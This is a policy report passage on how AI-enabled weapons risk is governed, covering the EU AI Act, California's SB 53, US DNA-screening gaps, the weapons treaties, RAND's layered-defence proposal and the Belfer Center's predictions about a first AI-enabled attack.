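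The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, or by other means. Those that sign the code's safety chapter agree to assess the risk that their models will help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Act does not cover AI used only for military purposes.

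California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon counts as such a risk if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Each company decides what goes into its plan, but breaking a published promise can be illegal. Incidents mostly have to cause actual harm before the law requires companies to report them, so a company that discovers a suspicious research project may have no duty to tell the state.

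Federal controls are weaker. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said in September 2026 that no US government policy required companies to evaluate models for biological risks to national security. Gounder adds that no law required Anthropic to build its classifier or publish its five cases. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, a June 2026 order set up a voluntary review of models before release. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models under agreements with developers.

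The state rules may not last, because a White House framework from March 2026 calls for federal law to override state AI laws. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), an opinion article, criticises the framework. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating a federal duty in their place, American developers would have fewer obligations at home than in Europe.

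US policy on synthesis screening has relied on conditions attached to research funding instead of a general duty on suppliers. A 2024 framework told federally funded scientists to buy custom DNA only from companies that screen orders. Such conditions affect universities most and do not directly bind private buyers who spend their own money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Members of Congress have proposed a legal duty to screen since 2023, but in September 2026 Gounder still listed DNA screening among the gaps in US rules.

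The two weapons treaties bind states, not AI companies. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, which describes a 2025 workshop of about 25 experts in Paris, says that the Biological Weapons Convention predates current AI and does not suit the problems AI creates. This is true of the convention's oversight, but its ban still applies to weapons that AI helps to design.

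Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have discussed ways to check compliance and a permanent system for reviewing new science since 2023, but had adopted neither by the end of 2025. In September 2025, US President Donald Trump proposed an AI system to help verify the treaty. Such a system could look for contradictions in declarations, publications and trade records, but it would have little way to resolve them because the treaty has no inspectors to visit laboratories.

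The OPCW is further along, partly because it already has inspectors and scientific staff. Together with Morocco, it held a conference on AI in 2024, and its scientific advisers have a working group on the subject. The group can recommend changes, but only the member states can adopt them.

### RAND's nine layers

In August 2026 RAND published a proposal to combine nine protective measures. According to Axios, the aims are to manage access to dangerous information, keep attackers from getting materials, detect misuse early and deter people from trying. Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, said that AI was advancing quickly in biology but that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

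The RAND team divided possible attackers into six types, from a person or small group with few resources to a state whose science nearly matches America's. Some, such as groups driven by ideology, are fairly easy to block but hard to deter, while states are hard to block but easier to deter, so no single measure can deal with all of them. One proposal is to let only vetted scientists use the biological data most open to misuse. Guerra accepts that biology has benefited from open data, and Axios notes that restrictions could slow research.

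The number of controls is a poor guide to how much protection they give. If four controls each stop half of all attackers and work independently, about 6% of attackers get past all four (0.5⁴). But if every control stops the same, less capable half, 50% get through. The real figure probably lies in between, since an attacker with money and training has an advantage at every stage. A fifth control of the same kind would help less than one that works against capable attackers.

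RAND also wants AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies to share warning signs, as ScholarPeer reports. One odd question to a chatbot or one odd order means little. If one customer in a million is an attacker, and each warning sign is 20 times as common among attackers as among other people, one sign raises the chance that a customer is an attacker to about 1 in 50,000. Three independent signs raise it to almost 1%. Police could reasonably look more closely at that customer, but more than 99 out of 100 such people would be innocent, and companies would be sharing private information about all of them.

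RAND's proposal covers only disasters about ten times the scale of COVID-19 or worse, meaning at least 70 million deaths. It barely addresses a chemical attack on a railway station, for which several of its measures would be too slow or too broad. The hardest measures would take more than four years to build, and several would be less effective if the United States acted alone. The design is plausible, but nobody has measured how much each layer would reduce the risk.

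### The Belfer Center's predictions

In October 2026, the Belfer Center, a policy institute at Harvard, published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, with Casper as lead author. The paper works backward from a hypothetical attack to the mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that made it possible. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack enabled by AI.

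In an interview for *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper defined a major attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is close to the threshold in SB 53. RAND's smallest disaster would kill over a million times as many people, so the two groups could recommend different safeguards even if they agreed on all the facts.

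He expects the harm to come through biology, chemistry or computer attacks, the areas that AI companies and government institutes already test most. A bombing or drone attack on this scale that depended on help from AI would suggest that the companies and institutes had been testing for the wrong dangers.

Casper also told Pazzanese that the attackers will probably use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. To test this, investigators would have to use company records or seized computers to establish which model the attackers used. They would also need evidence that the model made a real difference to the attack, because asking a chatbot for directions would not make an attack AI-enabled in any useful sense.

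An attack would count against the prediction if it used a closed model whose safeguards had passed strict independent tests, a model the attackers had stolen, or one a government had built for them. The word "poor" needs a definition in advance, because after a successful attack almost everyone will say that the safeguards were poor, and the prediction could then hardly fail. Published test results from before the attack would prevent this.

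It would also help to know whether attackers are using badly protected closed models or open-weight ones, because the two call for different responses. Companies can fix much of the problem with closed models through better classifiers and account checks. If attackers use open-weight models, governments will depend more on controls over materials, police work and public health.

These predictions concern how an attack would happen, so a year without an attack would not test them. Foiled plots could provide evidence sooner. MI5 has already caught would-be attackers using AI for reconnaissance. Security services could publish what kind of model such people used, whether it refused their requests and what they did next, without naming anyone or revealing the plot.
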